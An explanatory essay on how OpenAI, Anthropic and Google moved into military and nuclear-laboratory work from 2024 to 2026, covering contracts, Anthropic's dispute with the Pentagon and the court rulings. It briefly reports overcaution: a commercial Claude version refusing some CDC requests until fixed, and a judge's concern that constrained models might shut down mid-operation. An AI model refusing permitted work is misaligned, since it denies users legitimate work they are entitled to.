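OpenAI could have set a workable limit by specifying the permitted target instead of the purpose. A rule that let its models help stop only uncrewed aircraft in flight would have allowed the first shot and prohibited targeting crewed aircraft or the launch crew. It would also have allowed the shot during the invasion, so anyone who objects to supporting an invasion would have wanted a stricter rule.

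OpenAI took the opposite approach in July 2026, rejecting a fixed line between offence and defence in its new principles. It reasoned that the same operation may look offensive or defensive depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. The example of the armoured column supports this. But many useful rules have borderline cases, and OpenAI's preferred standard, "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, depends on context at least as much.

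Under the 2026 principles, OpenAI could support all three uses, including the strike on the launch crew, as long as people exercise that judgment and the use stays within the other limits. Humans must make informed decisions about the conditions for using a system, such as the types of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI also accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, where it expects government officials to provide the oversight. Nineteen months earlier, its leaders had told staff that the Anduril project was purely defensive. That assurance covered only one project, so the principles aren't evidence that OpenAI broke it, but they mean employees can no longer expect the same limit on the next deal.

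OpenAI has since written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zier's Pentagon background should help her understand how the military works, but may also make her more sympathetic to what it wants.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

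On 30 January 2025, eight weeks after the Anduril announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. Los Alamos would share the machine with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, and move it to a classified network. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help deploy the models and that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration.

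Much of the research is unrelated to weapons. The laboratories hoped to use the models to study disease, the power grid and fundamental physics, among other things. They also planned to use them in their nuclear security programme, whose stated aim, according to The Decoder, is to reduce the risk of nuclear war. By 28 August 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed "studying plutonium aging" among the supercomputer's future uses.

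In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory extended Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, in Anthropic's largest deal with a nuclear laboratory. Livermore had already run a pilot, and about 3,200 of its staff had tried the model at an event in March. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* lists nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit, along with energy and materials science, and suggests that scientists could use Claude to analyse nuclear simulations.

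All of these deployments came after the companies changed their rules, but not all of them required the changes. OpenAI's classified work on Venado probably did. Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, so a lawyer might have argued that a ban on "military and warfare" did not apply to it, but that argument would have been harder to defend for plutonium research for the nuclear arsenal. The ban would not have prevented the disease research or the earlier projects in which Los Alamos and OpenAI worked on AI safety and assessed the o1 model's reasoning.

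Anthropic had banned weapons design but never military customers, so its 2023 policy would have allowed most of the work Livermore described. Claude could help Livermore's scientists with fusion data or paperwork without an exception, but would have needed a new one to help design a warhead. Anthropic has not said whether "nuclear deterrence" research includes anything close to warhead design. Anthropic also built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories, to assess nuclear risks, and lists it among its past projects with the Energy Department. The classifier needed no change to Anthropic's weapons rules because it was meant to reduce nuclear danger.

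### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Defense Department said the contract would address national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*. "Enterprise" means running a large organisation, including its paperwork and staffing. "Warfighting" covers attack as well as defence, so OpenAI had accepted a broader brief than drone defence. About a year later, it rejected the distinction between attack and defence in its principles.

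Anthropic followed in July with a two-year agreement that had the same $200 million ceiling. The Pentagon could spend up to that amount but had not promised to. According to Anthropic, the company would work directly with the Pentagon to find uses for its models and build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning trained further on the department's own material. Eight months after the Palantir deal, Anthropic was therefore adapting its models to military data, as OpenAI had agreed to do with Anduril. The two sides would exchange performance data and operational feedback. Anthropic could learn more from this exchange than it had through Palantir, but only about what the Pentagon chose to share.

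Google and Elon Musk's company xAI also received $200 million contracts, CBS News reported. The Pentagon used Anthropic's technology under the programme to analyse images and other intelligence data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In early 2026 the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to agree to all lawful uses of Claude.

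## The companies' reasons and the objections to them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google defended their military work in similar terms. None of them set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements together contain four premises:

1. Democracies should lead in AI.
2. Their defence and intelligence agencies therefore need the best models.
3. A company does more good by supplying those agencies, with limits on use, than by staying out.
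4. The limits will hold.

Someone can accept the first two reasons and still oppose the contracts, because the last two depend on how much influence a supplier has. The Pentagon tested that influence in 2026, when it demanded the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose.

### Democratic leadership and the race

When Google withdrew its list of banned applications in February 2025, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". OpenAI had said almost the same thing in October 2024. Amodei went further in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that same month, proposing that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries willing to join it. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said democracies had to lead so that authoritarian states could not use AI to dominate the world militarily.

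Hassabis himself supplied the main objection. Ten days after Google's announcement, Axios' *AI+* (2025) published an interview in which he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. A developer has less time for testing when it fears falling behind, and a government that expects a military advantage has more reason to rush the developer.

He answered that the race is already under way. He said that rules work only if most nations agree to them, and that he saw less cooperation than before. The US and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety. If he is right, one company's refusal to sell to the Pentagon would not end the race. But this is mainly a reason for democracies to keep developing AI. Giving it to their militaries could still speed up the race, since a rival that sees the US military adopt a new model has a reason to do the same.

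### Models that make mistakes

To support the second premise, OpenAI argued that AI could help democracies "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". Hassabis told Axios that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited to do so. His examples were defences against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. These support a narrower claim than the premise, since few people who object to AI in targeting also object to better vaccines.

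Critics usually object that language models make too many errors to be used in war, as Khlaaf warned when OpenAI deleted its military ban. The companies partly agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models such as Gemini are too slow and too large to run on devices such as drones.

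Defenders can reply that agencies should use the models where a person can check the result. That is a good answer for translation and logistics, two of the uses OpenAI suggested in 2024, but a weaker one for intelligence analysis under time pressure. An officer who uses a model because there are too many reports to read can't check its summary against all of them.

### Supplying with limits or staying out

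OpenAI argued that a supplier can shape how governments use AI. In October 2024, it wrote that it wanted to work with the US government and its allies to help set norms for safe and responsible use in national security. A company that refuses all such work has little influence over those norms.

A related argument is that somebody else will supply the military anyway. When Google signed its classified contract in April 2026, it could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. By early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had done so too, as Nolan reported. Critics answer that a company isn't justified in supplying the military just because another would, in the same way that a chemist who sells poison to a murderer isn't excused because another shop would have sold it.

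The reply is that if the Pentagon will get a capable model either way, it is better for the model to come from a company that insists on limits. But this defence works only for a company whose limits are stricter than those of the company that would replace it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. If so, Google can't use this defence against a critic who would rather it had left the work to OpenAI.

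The argument also becomes more persuasive each time a company acts on it, because every new contract gives the next company another reason to sign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the same reasoning against Anthropic in February 2026, telling its executives that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Yet he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months during the changeover. The Pentagon could replace one supplier, though not immediately, but it would have found a joint refusal by several companies harder to ignore.

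### Money, the White House and a new president

Companies rarely give money as a reason for military work, so its influence is hard to prove. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each, and losing the government's favour can cost far more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic showed the court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The risk of such losses helps explain why companies accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026. It is weaker evidence about their motives in 2024, when nobody had threatened to exclude a supplier.

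Revenue can't fully explain Anthropic's conduct. The company risked its contract to keep two limits, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. But commercial interest and the companies' stated beliefs both supported the earlier decisions, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

The White House memorandum of 24 October 2024 explains the pace of the deals better than it explains the rule changes. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt frontier models and make contracting easier for private AI companies. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, feared the US could have the best team and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". OpenAI welcomed the memorandum the same day, saying it opened up the potential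 for more national security work. Anthropic announced its Palantir deal two weeks later, and OpenAI's partnership with Anduril followed in December.

But OpenAI had deleted its military ban in January, and Anthropic had announced its first exceptions in June. Two weeks is also very little time to negotiate a deal like the one with Palantir. The companies may have expected the memorandum, since President Biden had ordered it in October 2023, but there is no direct evidence that this expectation influenced OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules.

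The change of president can't explain what OpenAI and Anthropic did under Biden, but it may explain when Google acted. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google changed its principles weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is the only evidence for this explanation. Hassabis gave Axios other reasons, among them that capable models were now widely available, including Chinese and open-source ones. Such models had been widely available for some time before the inauguration, so this reason doesn't explain why Google chose February.

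The new administration's influence is much clearer in 2026. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### Anthropic refuses any lawful use

Hassabis stated the fourth premise most plainly when he told Axios that Google had "the right setup and the right committees" to weigh difficult military cases. Anthropic relied on contract terms, and it was still defending its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare when Hegseth issued his order.

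On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough, an objection that better models might one day remove. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible what "existing law was not written to address". Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers, and that an AI system could combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to obey the law would not prevent such profiling.

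On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on the 26th, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

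The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defence. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause work that used the company's models. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. A day later his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a response to the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

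Anthropic's two limits therefore survived, in the sense that the company never agreed to remove them. But it had already given up others in the same negotiations, and it could not have detected a breach of the two it kept. By keeping them, Anthropic also lost the influence it was supposed to have under the third premise. A company may have to choose between its limits and its influence if the customer can switch to another supplier.

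Defenders of the Pentagon think Anthropic asked for too much. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. This is a serious objection to any restriction that requires a phone call during an operation, but it is less convincing against a fixed contract term, which a commander can read beforehand.

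### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a separate court.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. The government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and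 Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

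Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But such refusals come from a model's training. A contract term that forbids mass surveillance can't make Claude stop working, and removing the term would not make Claude more predictable. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictability and distrust of the vendor were together enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every language model is somewhat unpredictable, so that argument depends mostly on distrust of Anthropic.

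Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different statutes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other government and commercial business. The different statutes do not fully explain the disagreement, because Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected that claim.

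On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company says in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed pro-executive rulings.

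Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's limits, because the courts can't make the Pentagon accept a company's terms. They can decide whether it may punish a company for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

### OpenAI's three restrictions

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract bars the Pentagon from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or to make high-stakes automated decisions. The first two restrictions are much the same as the limits Anthropic lost its contract for defending.

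Yet OpenAI also accepted "all lawful use", according to Nolan. The restrictions add little if they forbid only what is already illegal, but if they go further, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has published only part of the contract. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the published part seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but warned that other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

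In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was describing a rival's deal on the day he lost his own, so his judgement deserves some caution. OpenAI faced employee protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Public pressure could still influence a company after it had signed, but it is unclear whether the new wording restrains the Pentagon.

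### Google's staff in 2018, 2025 and 2026

Google's staff had less success. When the company dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, some employees posted mocking memes on an internal message board. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED she was concerned that the company had abandoned the commitment without consulting employees or the public. Hassabis told Axios that Google's values had not changed, saying, "We're the same people who we were yesterday." But staff no longer had a written rule to which they could hold the people in charge.

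In April 2026, more than 560 Google employees signed an open letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work. The next day, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

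Google gave up the right to forbid lawful uses. The contract also requires it to adjust or remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses, as Bullock explained to Nolan. Bullock had seen no such term in the published part of OpenAI's agreement.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent this. By his own account, he drafted a 25-page proposal with binding contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, but Turner had not received an assessment by the time Google signed. He then resigned. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and had publicly backed Anthropic in court. He left Google later in the summer, although there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

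In 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed the letter against Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. The 2026 protest was smaller, but that only partly explains the different outcome. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had closed the social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organise. Google also never clearly told employees that it was negotiating the deal, so some did not know there was a deal to protest.

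The work had also changed. Maven was a single project with a known purpose and a renewal date, which gave the protesters something specific to stop. The 2026 contract covers general-purpose models on a classified network, where Google's staff can't see how the military uses them. Google's reviewers can still reject a project whose purpose is clear in advance, and their review reportedly led the company to stop bidding for a military drone contract. But an officer who asks Gemini to rank targets on the classified network doesn't have to submit the request to those reviewers.
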